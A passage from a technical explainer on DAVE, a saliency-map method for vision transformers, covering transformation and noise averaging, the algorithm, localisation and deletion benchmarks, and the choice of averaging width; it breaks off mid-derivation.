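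Averaging is easier to justify when a map contains a pattern fixed to the image frame. Suppose every map has faint stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, the width of a patch. Rotating each map back to undo the image's rotation also turns the stripes, so they lie at many angles in the average and partly cancel.

The cancellation depends on how far the stripes move. At distance $r$ from the centre, a rotation of up to $w$ either way moves the pattern by up to $rw$ in each direction. Where this motion runs straight across the stripes, and if we treat the short arc as a straight line, the average leaves a fraction

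$$\frac{\sin a}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{2\pi r w}{16}.$$

For $w$ of 20 degrees (0.349 radians) and $r$ of 50 pixels, $a$ is 6.85 and about 8% of the pattern remains. The stripes sweep past the pixel over 35 pixels, more than two full periods. At 5 pixels from the centre, they sweep over only 3.5 pixels and about 92% of the pattern remains.

How much of a striped pattern survives averaging over rotations depends on the stripes' direction as well as their distance from the centre. Directly to the right of the centre, rotation moves the pattern almost vertically, so vertical stripes slide along their own length and change little. About 94% of the vertical stripe pattern survives there, even 50 pixels from the centre. A patch grid has both vertical and horizontal lines, so over parts of the image averaging removes one set and leaves the other.

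Shifts work equally well across the whole image because they move the pattern by the same distance at every pixel. If DAVE's shifts are uniformly distributed up to 22.4 pixels, averaging over them leaves about 7% of the stripes. A limit of 16 or 24 pixels would leave none, because the shifts would cover a whole number of periods.

| Pixel | Left after rotations up to 20° | Left after shifts up to 22.4 pixels |
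|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels from the centre, motion across the stripes | 92% | 7% |
| 50 pixels from the centre, motion across the stripes | 8% | 7% |
| 50 pixels from the centre, motion along the stripes | 94% | 7% |

These figures are again for exact averages. With 50 random shifts, chance alone typically leaves about 14% of the stripes.

Broad patterns largely survive both kinds of averaging. The same shifts leave 94% of a fixed pattern with a period of 224 pixels, the width of the frame. Centre bias, a general tendency to give high scores to the middle of the image, is a pattern of this kind, so these averages cannot remove it, although they are well suited to removing a patch grid.

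### Averaging over noise is a convolution over images

DAVE also adds random noise to each copy of the image. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, write the SmoothGrad map as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the independent Gaussian noise $z$ in each pixel value. DAVE averages the effective transformation in this way, so that the noise average doesn't bring operator variation back in.

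Wróbel and colleagues show that such an average is a convolution. Let $W(x)$ be the map of image $x$ and $K$ the Gaussian density. Substituting $u = x + z$ gives

$$\int W(x+z)\,K(z)\,dz = \int W(u)\,K(u-x)\,du.$$

Every image $u$ contributes its own map, with a weight that falls as $u$ gets further from $x$. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, this weighted average is the convolution of $W$ with $K$ over the space of images, which has one dimension for every pixel value. Noise averaging mixes the scores that one pixel receives across many similar images, whereas blurring the finished map mixes the scores of neighbouring pixels.

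The convolution is very effective against the kind of ripple that makes a nearly invariant model's gradient unstable. For the discrepancy $0.01\sin(1000x)$, the slope reaches 10. Averaging over noise multiplies it by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$:

| Noise, $\sigma$ | Steps on an 8-bit brightness scale | Largest remaining slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.00004 |

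By contrast, the gradient of $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ changes linearly with the pixels, so positive and negative noise cancel and the average is the original gradient. Like rotation averaging, noise averaging removes fast changes and keeps slow ones, but it does so in every direction in the space of images, while rotation averaging does so only along a single curve.

Adding noise doesn't move the content relative to the patch grid, so averaging over it doesn't weaken stripes fixed to the frame. Independent noise of equal strength on every pixel has the same distribution after an orthogonal transformation, so averaging over it preserves any equivariance a map already has but doesn't add any. Ye and Farnia's upper bound on the difference between the smoothed map and the plain gradient grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so more noise may also take the map further from that gradient.

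### The hypothesis behind combining the averages

A simple formula for Wróbel and colleagues' working hypothesis about well-trained models is

$$e(x) = S(x) + P + N(x).$$

If the signal $S$ moves with the image, the pattern $P$ stays in the frame, and the noise $N$ has a much higher frequency than the signal, then averaging over small transformations keeps $S$ and weakens $P$, and averaging over noise weakens $N$.

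The assumption about $S$ fails if the model uses different evidence at different angles. Suppose it recognises a boat partly from a level horizon, and relies more on the hull when the picture tilts. The average would mix the two explanations and might match neither. A related failure occurs in Swin-T, a window-based transformer. When Nishankar and colleagues shifted its input by whole multiples of the window width in their work on HiLRP, the model's computation still changed, because its 7 × 7 windows don't line up with the 2 × 2 blocks in which it later merges patches.

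The gradient maps before and after these shifts had a Spearman correlation of only 0.41 to 0.61, compared with about 0.90 for HiLRP. Most of the gradient's instability therefore seems to come from the method, which fits the hypothesis. But HiLRP's maps also agreed less when the model's computation changed more, which suggests that the signal itself doesn't move exactly with the image. Standard ViTs don't have these windows, so the size of the effect could be quite different in them.

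The pattern $P$ is also unlikely to be completely fixed. In a gradient map, the strength of the pattern in each patch depends on that patch's token, and therefore on the image. Averaging over shifts can still cancel stripes whose strength varies with the content if they alternate quickly enough. It can't cancel any part of the pattern that keeps the same sign across a patch, which would remain as a smooth addition to the signal.

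The assumption about $N$ could mean that the noise has a high frequency across the pixels of one map, as speckle does, or that it changes quickly as the image changes. The convolution result concerns only the second meaning. Noise averaging would not change speckle that is identical for all nearby images. Noise that changes slowly, such as attention that moves from a bird's head to its wing over 15 degrees, would also largely remain. If the model really does respond sharply to a faint texture, the average would remove part of the signal.

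Even if all three assumptions hold, $S$ might not describe the model. An edge detector applied to the image produces a map that moves almost perfectly with the image when it is transformed. If an attribution method added such edges to its maps, averaging would keep them along with the real signal. Equivariance can't distinguish the two, because both move with the image.

Researchers could directly estimate at least the $P$ part of this decomposition by averaging the unaligned maps of many unrelated photographs, since the content varies from picture to picture while the frame stays the same. Wróbel and colleagues support the decomposition with example maps, in which the grid fades after averaging over transformations and the speckle fades after adding noise. They don't report how much of a typical map belongs to each part.

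## The DAVE procedure and the tests of it

DAVE uses a single loop to target operator variation, the patch grid and fine noise. It holds the network's input-dependent weights fixed, computes a gradient for each of 50 altered copies of the image, and averages the results. In the tests by Wróbel and colleagues, DAVE's maps usually put more of their score on the right object than maps from other methods do. None of these tests measures whether the maps rotate with the image.

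### The algorithm step by step

To explain the logit of one class for an image $x$, the algorithm repeats four steps 50 times:

1. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ and a random transformation $\tau$, which combines a possible flip, a rotation and a shift. Add the noise to the image, then transform it.
2. Run the network on this copy with the input-dependent weights detached.
3. Take the gradient of the logit with respect to the copy's pixels.
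4. Apply the inverse transformation to the gradient, so that each score returns to the pixel it belongs to, and add the result to a running total.

It then divides the total by 50 and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the original image:

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\tau_i^{-1}\Big(W\big(\tau_i(x+\epsilon_i)\big)\Big)\right)\odot x,$$

where $W$ is the effective transformation of the whole network and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

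Detaching a number leaves its value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. DAVE gives every layer two copies of its input, one of them detached. The layer computes its weights, such as the attention matrix, from the detached copy and applies them to the other copy. The two copies are equal, so the layer's output is the same as usual, but the gradient flows only through the copy that isn't detached. One modified forward pass and one backward pass therefore give $W$ for the whole network, without building a large matrix for each layer.

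DAVE multiplies the averaged weights by the clean, upright image as its last step. This avoids the problem that blending pixels and then multiplying gives a different result from multiplying and then blending. But it also copies the image's detail into the map. If the averaged weights were 1 at every pixel, the map would be the photograph, which is sharp and rotates perfectly with the image but contains no information about the model. A sharp DAVE map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on fine detail. An equivariance test would need to check both the averaged weights before the multiplication and the finished map.

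Pixels with a value of zero always get a score of zero. If the multiplication uses the network's normalised input values, zero represents an average colour, so a mid-grey object can score low even when the model relies on it. Input×gradient has the same weakness.

Rotating a copy pushes the corners of the photograph out of the frame, so those pixels get no score from that copy, but the published algorithm still divides their total by 50. With angles spread evenly up to 20 degrees, a copy loses about 7% of the frame on average. Unless the code corrects for this, DAVE's maps fade towards the corners, which slightly favours objects in the middle.

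### The transformations and the noise

Wróbel and colleagues draw rotation angles uniformly between −20 and 20 degrees, a range they chose from the probability curves described earlier. They also shift the image by up to a tenth of its size (22.4 pixels) in each direction and flip it horizontally half the time. Pixels shifted off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so a shift by a whole number of pixels can be reversed exactly. Rotating an image back by the same angle only approximately restores the original.

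A flip moves a pixel at the left edge 223 pixels to the right, so it doesn't fit the mathematical description of DAVE, which requires every transformation to lie near the identity. In their slides, Wróbel and colleagues instead say that the neighbourhood should consist of small changes that preserve the model's output. Flips may preserve the output for most photographs, because mirroring an object such as a goldfinch doesn't change its class and ViT training often includes flips. They are less suitable for street signs or clock faces. The paper measures how the class probabilities respond to rotation and noise, but not to flips or shifts.

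The noise is stronger than the phrase "small perturbations" suggests. For standard ViTs, Wróbel and colleagues don't simply add noise to the image. They draw a number $t$ between 0 and 0.5 for each copy and use

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + \sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\;\epsilon,$$

where each entry of $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The image fades as the noise grows, so that an image with variance 1 keeps that variance.

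| $t$ | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Noise relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 |

The noise outweighs the image when $t$ exceeds 0.29. If $t$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, this is true of 41% of the copies. With the usual ImageNet normalisation, a noise standard deviation of 0.87 corresponds to about 50 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The algorithm adds the noise before rotating the image, so interpolation averages neighbouring noise values and weakens the noise somewhat.

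The convolution result from the previous section also no longer applies exactly, because it describes an average over images centred on $x$, and fading centres these copies on greyer versions of $x$. Wróbel and colleagues found the mixed-scale noise more robust for standard ViTs, but they don't report figures for the comparison.

To guide the choice of noise, they measured how the class probability changed when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 2. The probability changed more for ViT-B/16 as the noise increased, but stayed comparatively stable for DeiT-III-B/16. At $t = 0.5$ the noise is 1.73 times as strong as the image, which is near the top of that range. For ViT-B/16 in particular, some of the 50 gradients may describe how the network processes an image it no longer recognises.

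### The grid test

Wróbel and colleagues assembled 500 two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs. The four photographs in each grid come from different classes, and the model classifies each one correctly with high confidence. For each class, they computed a map of the whole grid, discarded the negative scores, and measured the share of the positive score inside the cell showing that class.

Any map that is the same for all four classes averages exactly 25% on this test, because its shares in the four cells add up to 100%. The grid test therefore rules out the uninformative maps that an equivariance score would reward, such as the constant map and the edge detector.

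These are the average shares, in percent:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 42.58 | 34.62 | 28.96 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
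| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

The DINO model learned its features without labels. Wróbel and colleagues froze it and trained a single linear layer on top to classify ImageNet.

DAVE scores highest on all four models, beating the next-best method by 1.3 to 11.9 points. The large leads on the two DeiT models are unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller leads on ViT-B/16 and DINO are less certain because the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the average score per grid has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 500 grids is 0.9 points. The error of the difference between two methods could be smaller because all methods are tested on the same grids.

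DAVE's lead is largest on DeiT-III-B/16, which tolerated noise well in the noise measurements, and much smaller on ViT-B/16, which didn't. This would be expected if heavy noise helps only when the model can still recognise the image, but two models are too few to establish that explanation.

On this test, SmoothGrad is 1.6 points better than input×gradient on ViT-B/16 and 1.5 points better on DeiT-III-B/16, but slightly worse on the other two models. Averaging the full gradient over noise therefore helps little here, at least with the default settings that Wróbel and colleagues used for the rival methods. AttnLRP changes the backward pass instead of averaging. It improves on input×gradient by 25.7 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 27.5 for DAVE, but by only 4.2 points on DINO, compared with 18.1 for DAVE.

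A grid of four photographs is unlike the images the models were trained on, and attention mixes information across the cells. A pixel in the wrong cell can affect the logit, so even a perfectly faithful map might score less than 100%.

### The bounding-box test

The other localisation test uses ordinary validation images and measures the share of the positive score inside the box around the labelled object. DAVE leads on three of the four models:

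| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 55.33 | 62.72 | 67.32 | 69.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 56.02 | 60.78 | 68.10 | 70.93 |
| LeGrad | 80.06 | 77.83 | 77.54 | 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 60.75 | 68.16 | 77.65 | 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 80.82 | 79.62 | 81.94 | 81.56 |
| DAVE | 78.60 | 82.23 | 82.43 | 83.38 |

On ViT-B/16, both Chefer-LRP and LeGrad beat DAVE. Elsewhere, DAVE leads the next-best method by 0.5 to 2.6 points, so the coarse patch-level methods find the object nearly as well.

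This test is also easier to pass without using the model. A constant map scores the share of the image that the box covers, which averaged 59% in the ImageNet sample that Nishankar and colleagues used. Input×gradient on ViT-B/16 scores no higher than that. Any fading at the corners would also help DAVE slightly in this test, but not in the grid test, where all four cells would fade equally.

### Deleting the least important pixels

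Wróbel and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test that sets the lowest-scoring pixels to zero first, so the class probability curve should stay as flat as possible. DAVE's curves were the flattest on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16 and among the flattest on DeiT-B/16. The paper plots the curves but doesn't tabulate the areas under them.

Wróbel and colleagues describe DAVE as the most stable method under deletion, where stability refers to the class probability as pixels are removed. The map stays the same throughout the test, so the result is not direct evidence of whether the map would change if the image were rotated.

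The test may favour DAVE. A map that multiplies by the image, as DAVE's does, gives low scores to pixels close to zero, and setting those pixels to zero hardly changes the picture. If the multiplication and the deletion both use normalised values, the earliest deletions have little effect on the model's output, whatever the model relies on. LeGrad and Chefer-LRP don't have this advantage. Input×gradient does, but its curve is still worse than DAVE's.

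A map's smoothness also affects how well it does on the test. Suppose two maps assign the same average score to a bird, but one is speckled. The test deletes the background before the bird when it follows the smooth map, but it deletes low-scoring pixels inside the bird early on when it follows the speckled one. The speckled map does worse partly because scattered holes make a picture hard to recognise.

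### Separating the averaging from the frozen weights

The February 2026 version reports no equivariance score for rotation or any other transformation. For standard ViTs, it also has no numerical test that separates the benefit of averaging over rotations from that of dropping operator variation, and it shows the separate stages only in the example maps mentioned earlier. Wróbel and colleagues' slides on DAVE from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, compare maps with and without operator variation for a panda, a butterfly and an airliner, but again only visually.

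The paper's results on B-cos networks come closer to a numerical comparison. A B-cos network replaces ordinary linear layers with ones whose weights depend on the input and, through training, align with it. Such a network comes with its own explanation, which multiplies these input-dependent weights by the image. In DAVE's terms, that is the effective transformation without any averaging. Wróbel and colleagues tested an ordinary B-cos ViT and one with a convolutional stem, a few convolutional layers that process the image before attention begins:

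| Map | Grid, no stem | Grid, with stem | Box, no stem | Box, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 55.71 | 55.38 | 65.29 | 66.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.27 | 61.30 | 68.16 | 69.59 |
| Built-in B-cos explanation | 79.67 | 87.66 | 69.41 | 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 | 88.43 | 78.55 | 79.63 |

If we treat the built-in explanation as DAVE without averaging, freezing the weights adds 24.0 and 32.3 points on the grid, and averaging adds another 4.3 and 0.8. In the box test, freezing adds 4.1 and 8.9 points, and averaging adds 9.1 and 4.0. So averaging helps little with finding the right class among four pictures, but noticeably more with concentrating the score on a single object.

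The averaging here still combines rotations, shifts, flips and noise, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rotation. Wróbel and colleagues used plain additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for B-cos models, much weaker than the noise they used for standard ViTs. B-cos training is also designed to make the effective weights informative, so in a standard ViT freezing the weights may help less and averaging may have more to improve.

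DAVE also makes the stem less important. On the grid, the version with a stem is 8.0 points ahead with the built-in explanation and 4.4 points ahead with DAVE. In the box test, the gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.1. Wróbel and colleagues consider this useful because most modern ViTs have no such stem. The smaller gaps also fit their claim that averaging removes artefacts caused by cutting the image into patches, though noise averaging could have contributed.

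### An independent comparison

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives LRP rules from game theory, tests transformation averaging in a more controlled way on a standard ViT-B/16. It compares the same LRP rule with and without averaging over 50 transformed copies of each image. The rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, and holds attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation fixed. The test set has 565 ImageNet images with exact outlines of the objects.

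| Measure | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the score inside the outline | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| Images whose top pixel is inside the outline | 0.724 | 0.761 |
| Share of the top-ranked pixels inside the outline | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.72 |
| Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.115 |
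| Seconds per image | 0.10 | 4.93 |

Averaging moved the maps slightly towards the objects but made them less faithful on the flipping test, which measures how well a map's ranking identifies the pixels that affect the output. The confidence intervals for the two flipping scores don't overlap. The maps' sensitivity to small differences in the input hardly changed, probably because the rule was already much steadier than the plain gradient, whose Max-Sensitivity was 1.290.

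This result is a reason not to assume that a cleaner map is more faithful. It doesn't show that averaging makes DAVE less faithful, because DAVE uses a different underlying rule. It also doesn't show whether averaging helps the map rotate with the image, because the sensitivity scores don't test rotation.

The same paper included DAVE among its baselines and tuned every adjustable method on 50 separate images. LRP-γ, a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, had the highest baseline score for the share inside the outline, at 0.644, and AttnLRP matched it after rounding. DAVE therefore scored no higher than 0.644 and didn't clearly beat AttnLRP, although it led AttnLRP by 18 points in Wróbel and colleagues' box test on ViT-B/16.

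Several differences could explain this. Wróbel and colleagues ran the rival methods with default settings, whereas *Playing the Network Backward* tuned them. The two papers also used different trained weights for ViT-B/16, and object outlines are a stricter test than boxes. Each paper also proposes its own method, which performs best in that paper's tests.

Tuning seems to matter for SmoothGrad too. With 50 samples and noise equal to 20% of the input range, it raised the share inside the outline from 0.411 for the plain gradient to 0.517, and the top pixel fell inside the outline in 71% of images instead of 36%. The conclusion that noise averaging hardly helps should therefore be limited to Wróbel and colleagues' tests and settings.

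### How many samples are enough, and what they cost

Wróbel and colleagues chose 50 samples after tracking how much the running average changed with each new sample. They summed the absolute changes over all pixels and took the median over 6,000 images. This median fell steadily and was on the order of 1 after about 100 samples.

A steady fall in this measure says little about whether the average is accurate. If $A_n$ is the average after $n$ samples and $W_n$ is the newest sample, then

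$$A_n - A_{n-1} = \frac{W_n - A_{n-1}}{n}.$$

Dividing by $n$ shrinks each change even if the samples are pure noise. For independent samples with a typical deviation of $s$, the change at step 50 is about $s/50$, while the remaining error in the average is about $s/\sqrt{50}$, seven times as large. A total of 1 is also hard to interpret without knowing the total score of a typical map.

The paper also reports, more usefully, that the localisation and deletion results didn't improve noticeably beyond 50 samples. But these results are averages over many images, where random errors in single maps partly cancel, so someone inspecting one photograph may need more samples. Running DAVE twice with different random draws and comparing the maps would show whether 50 is enough for that photograph.

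The amount of computation is proportional to the number of samples, so 50 samples take 50 modified forward and backward passes. Memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, as it does for the other methods in the comparison. Wróbel and colleagues don't report running times. The timings in *Playing the Network Backward* give an idea of how much averaging slows the computation, though they are for a different rule. With averaging, each image took 4.93 seconds instead of 0.10. Five seconds is rarely a problem for a single image, but at that speed, maps for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take about 68 hours on one graphics processor instead of 1.4.

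Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and suggest more efficient sampling. They also note that someone still has to choose the transformations by hand, and would like a method that selects them automatically for each model.

### Bias terms and human readers

DAVE leaves out the constants that the network adds at each layer. Suppose one layer doubles its input and adds 3, and the next halves the result and adds 1. An input of 4 gives 11 and then 6.5. The effective transformation is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the input gets a score of 4. The remaining 2.5 comes from the constants, so the map doesn't show it.

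In a ViT, the position embeddings and the starting value of the class token are constants of this kind. Their contribution varies between images because later layers multiply them by weights that depend on the image. DAVE doesn't credit a patch that affects the logit mainly by changing the weight on a constant. Wróbel and colleagues list the missing bias contributions as an open problem in their slides. FullGrad+, which Mehri and colleagues used to test LibraGrad, includes bias terms, so there is at least one way to assign them to parts of the image.

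Even without biases, DAVE's scores wouldn't add up to the logit, because the weights come from 50 altered copies of the image but are multiplied by the original.

The slides also list as future work a human study that the paper's reviewers had asked for. Such a study could test whether DAVE's maps help people predict a model's mistakes or notice that it relies on the background. Asking people which map looks best would be less informative, because people tend to prefer maps that outline the object, even when the model's decision depends on something else.

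## How the width of the neighbourhood is chosen

In their slides, Wróbel and colleagues give DAVE's rule as averaging over small image changes that preserve the model's output. For rotation, they used their probability curves to choose a range of 20 degrees in either direction for all three models.

The paper doesn't say how small a change has to be. An explicit version of the rule would need a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

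$$w(x) = \max\big\{\,w : |p_c(R_\theta x) - p_c(x)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } |\theta| \le w\,\big\}.$$

The width depends heavily on this tolerance. If the probability falls by $0.0002\,\theta^2$, with $\theta$ in degrees, a tolerance of 0.02 gives a width of 10 degrees and a tolerance of 0.08 gives 20.

In the February 2026 version, Wróbel and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D.2 for an analysis of transformation ranges, but that appendix only lists the settings. The paper gives no localisation or deletion score for any width other than 20 degrees, and their ICML 2026 slides don't compare widths either. Neither source shows that 20 degrees works better than 10 or 40, though it may be a good choice.

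### Equal outputs can come from different evidence

The reasoning behind the rule is that if a tilted goldfinch gets the same probability as an upright one, the model is probably recognising it by the same features. The aligned maps are then repeated noisy measurements of those features, and their mean should be more accurate than any single map. It is plausible that the model uses the same features when the tilt is very small, but a flat probability curve doesn't prove it.

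For example, suppose a bird's head contributes $3 - |\theta|/10$ to the logit and its wing contributes $1 + |\theta|/10$. The logit is 4 at every angle, so the whole range up to 20 degrees satisfies the rule. In the upright image, the head contributes three times as much as the wing. The average tilt is 10 degrees, so the averaged map gives the head and the wing 2 each, which is wrong for the upright image.

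The rule can also exclude angles that belong in the average. If rotation raises a competing class's logit from 0 to 2 while the goldfinch logit stays at 3, the goldfinch probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, even though the evidence for the goldfinch logit may not have changed.

Tetkova (2023) found in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* that explanations of convolutional networks were typically less robust to augmentation than classification performance, whether or not the networks had been trained with augmentation. If the maps differ only by noise, averaging is the right remedy, so this finding alone is not an argument against pooling them.

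A stricter rule would compare the model's behaviour around each image as well as its output for that image. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) argue that a stable method should give similar explanations when the model behaves similarly. They use each image's map to predict the logit linearly near that image, then check whether the predictions from two nearby images agree at their midpoint.

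They tested this on 50 images with ResNet-50. Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative map that is 1 almost everywhere, got a perfect 0.00 on the usual stability measure. On their measure it scored 3.70, the worst of the nine methods, while the plain gradient scored 0.00 after rounding. The midpoint test suits tiny pixel changes better than rotations, because the midpoint between an upright image and one rotated by 20 degrees shows both images superimposed.

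### One width for every image

DAVE keeps explaining the original class even when the model assigns a rotated copy to another class. Suppose the model classifies an image as "goldfinch" but changes its prediction once the image tilts by more than 12 degrees in either direction. With angles spread evenly up to 20 degrees, the model assigns about 20 of the 50 copies (40%) to another class. The gradients for those copies still describe evidence for "goldfinch". Engstrom and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 suggest that class changes within 30 degrees are common, although ViTs may differ.

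DAVE also applies its transformations together, whereas Wróbel and colleagues measured the response to rotation and noise separately. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 3, and rotation lowers it by 1.5, noise by 1.5 and a shift by 0.5. None of these changes the predicted class alone, but if the effects add up, all three together reduce the margin to −0.5 and the class changes.

The noise setting doesn't follow the rule closely either. ViT-B/16 tolerates less noise than DeiT-III-B/16, so under the rule it should get less, but the paper lists the same noise range for all standard ViTs.

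To check the width for a single image, one could test every whole degree of rotation from −20 to 20. This takes 41 forward passes and no gradients, which is less compute than DAVE's 50 forward and backward passes. The same check works for noise, by raising its strength until the margin has fallen by a chosen amount.

However, choosing a separate width for each image can bring back some of the instability that averaging was meant to remove. If an upright photograph passes the test up to 20 degrees and a slightly rotated copy passes only up to 12, their maps are averaged over different ranges. The bound on how much an averaged map can change under rotation assumes equal ranges, so it no longer applies.

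### Wider averages are steadier but less specific to the image

Averaging over a wider neighbourhood makes the map steadier, because the neighbourhoods of nearby images overlap more. It also brings in images that are less like the original. A simple model shows this trade-off.

Suppose that the evidence drifts away from the upright map by a distance $q\theta^2$, always in the same direction. Averaging over angles up to $w$ either way leaves a drift error of $qw^2/3$. Suppose also that each degree adds independent noise of length $s$. The average then contains about $2w$ independent noise maps, which leaves a noise error of $s/\sqrt{2w}$. The squared total error is

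$$\left(\frac{qw^2}{3}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{2w}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad w = \left(\frac{9s^2}{8q^2}\right)^{1/5}.$$

With the invented values $q = 0.0015$ and $s = 1$, the best width is about 14 degrees:

| Width either way | Drift error | Noise error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10° | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 14° | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 20° | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
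| 30° | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Because of the fifth root, the best width changes fairly little when the noise or drift changes. Doubling the noise raises the best width only to 18 degrees, and doubling the drift lowers it to 10 or 11. Wróbel and colleagues report neither quantity for a real ViT, and their output-stability rule doesn't measure the drift, as the example of the bird's head and wing shows.

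Shifts remove the patch grid better than rotations do, so wide rotations aren't needed for that purpose. In an exact average, shifts of up to 8 pixels either way would be enough, because they cover one full patch width. The patch size therefore suggests a width for shifts, but nothing in the architecture suggests one for rotations.

### The trade-off in Gaussian smoothing

Ye and Farnia studied a similar trade-off for SmoothGrad. They call a map stable if networks trained on slightly different data produce similar maps for the same image, which is different from stability under rotation. They define fidelity narrowly, as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so a smoothed map could have low fidelity and still describe the model's broader behaviour well.

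Their theorems compare two training sets that differ in one example, and bound the expected effect of that difference on the map. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the bound for the plain gradient by

$$\left(\frac{A}{2\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)}.$$

$A$ depends on the sizes of the network's weights, $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. If $\beta c = 1$, quadrupling the noise halves the bound. If $\beta c = 9$, doubling the noise lowers the bound by only 7%. The factor is below 1 only when $\sigma$ exceeds $A/2$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any benefit from very weak noise.

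The bound falls to zero as the noise grows, but so does the map. The proof relies on Stein's lemma, which expresses a smoothed gradient using only the model's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z}{\sigma^2}\,f(x+z)\right].$$

The smoothed gradient therefore can't be longer than the typical size of the output divided by $\sigma$. In the theorem, the noisy inputs are normalised, which keeps the output bounded, so every network's map approaches zero everywhere as $\sigma$ grows without limit.

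To limit the loss of fidelity, the paper proves that the smoothed map differs from the plain gradient by at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$ on average over training runs, where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. The product $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is roughly the distance between the image and its noisy copies. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt{m}$ is 388, so even weak noise on each pixel adds up to a large distance.

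Ye and Farnia compared maps from pairs of networks on 512 ImageNet images, using noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range and 100 samples per map. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical maps. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in either map's top 500.

| Networks | Map | SSIM, plain → smoothed | Overlap, plain → smoothed |
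|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training data | Gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
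| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing raised the number of pixels shared by the two ResNet-50s' gradients from roughly 57 to 109 out of 500. SSIM didn't always improve, particularly between Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T.

The direct distance between the two networks' maps kept falling as the noise increased, though some of that fall would be expected if the maps themselves shrink. SSIM and overlap, by contrast, were highest at an intermediate noise level. Ye and Farnia suggest that the best level depends on the use, since debugging a misclassification needs more fidelity, while looking for general patterns in the data needs more stability.

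### How much carries over from noise to rotation

The fidelity result has a simple counterpart for rotation. The averaged map can't differ from the upright map by more than the most different single aligned map in the range does. Widening the range can raise this limit but never lower it. If the maps rotate exactly with the image, the limit is zero at every width, so averaging over rotations leaves the upright map unchanged, whereas averaging over noise can still change it.

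The stability theorem doesn't apply to averaging over rotations, because Stein's lemma needs Gaussian noise in every direction in the space of images, and rotation moves the image along a single curve. The theorem also covers only simple layered networks without attention. It doesn't apply directly to the noise part of DAVE either, because the lemma is about gradients and DAVE averages effective transformations.

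Stein's lemma does, however, give partial support to DAVE's output-stability rule when noise is added. Let $\delta(x) = f(Rx) - f(x)$ be the change in the logit under an orthogonal rotation $R$, and let $r$ be its root-mean-square size over noisy copies of the image. Applying the lemma to $\delta$ shows that the smoothed gradients of the original and rotated images, once aligned, differ by at most

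$$\frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

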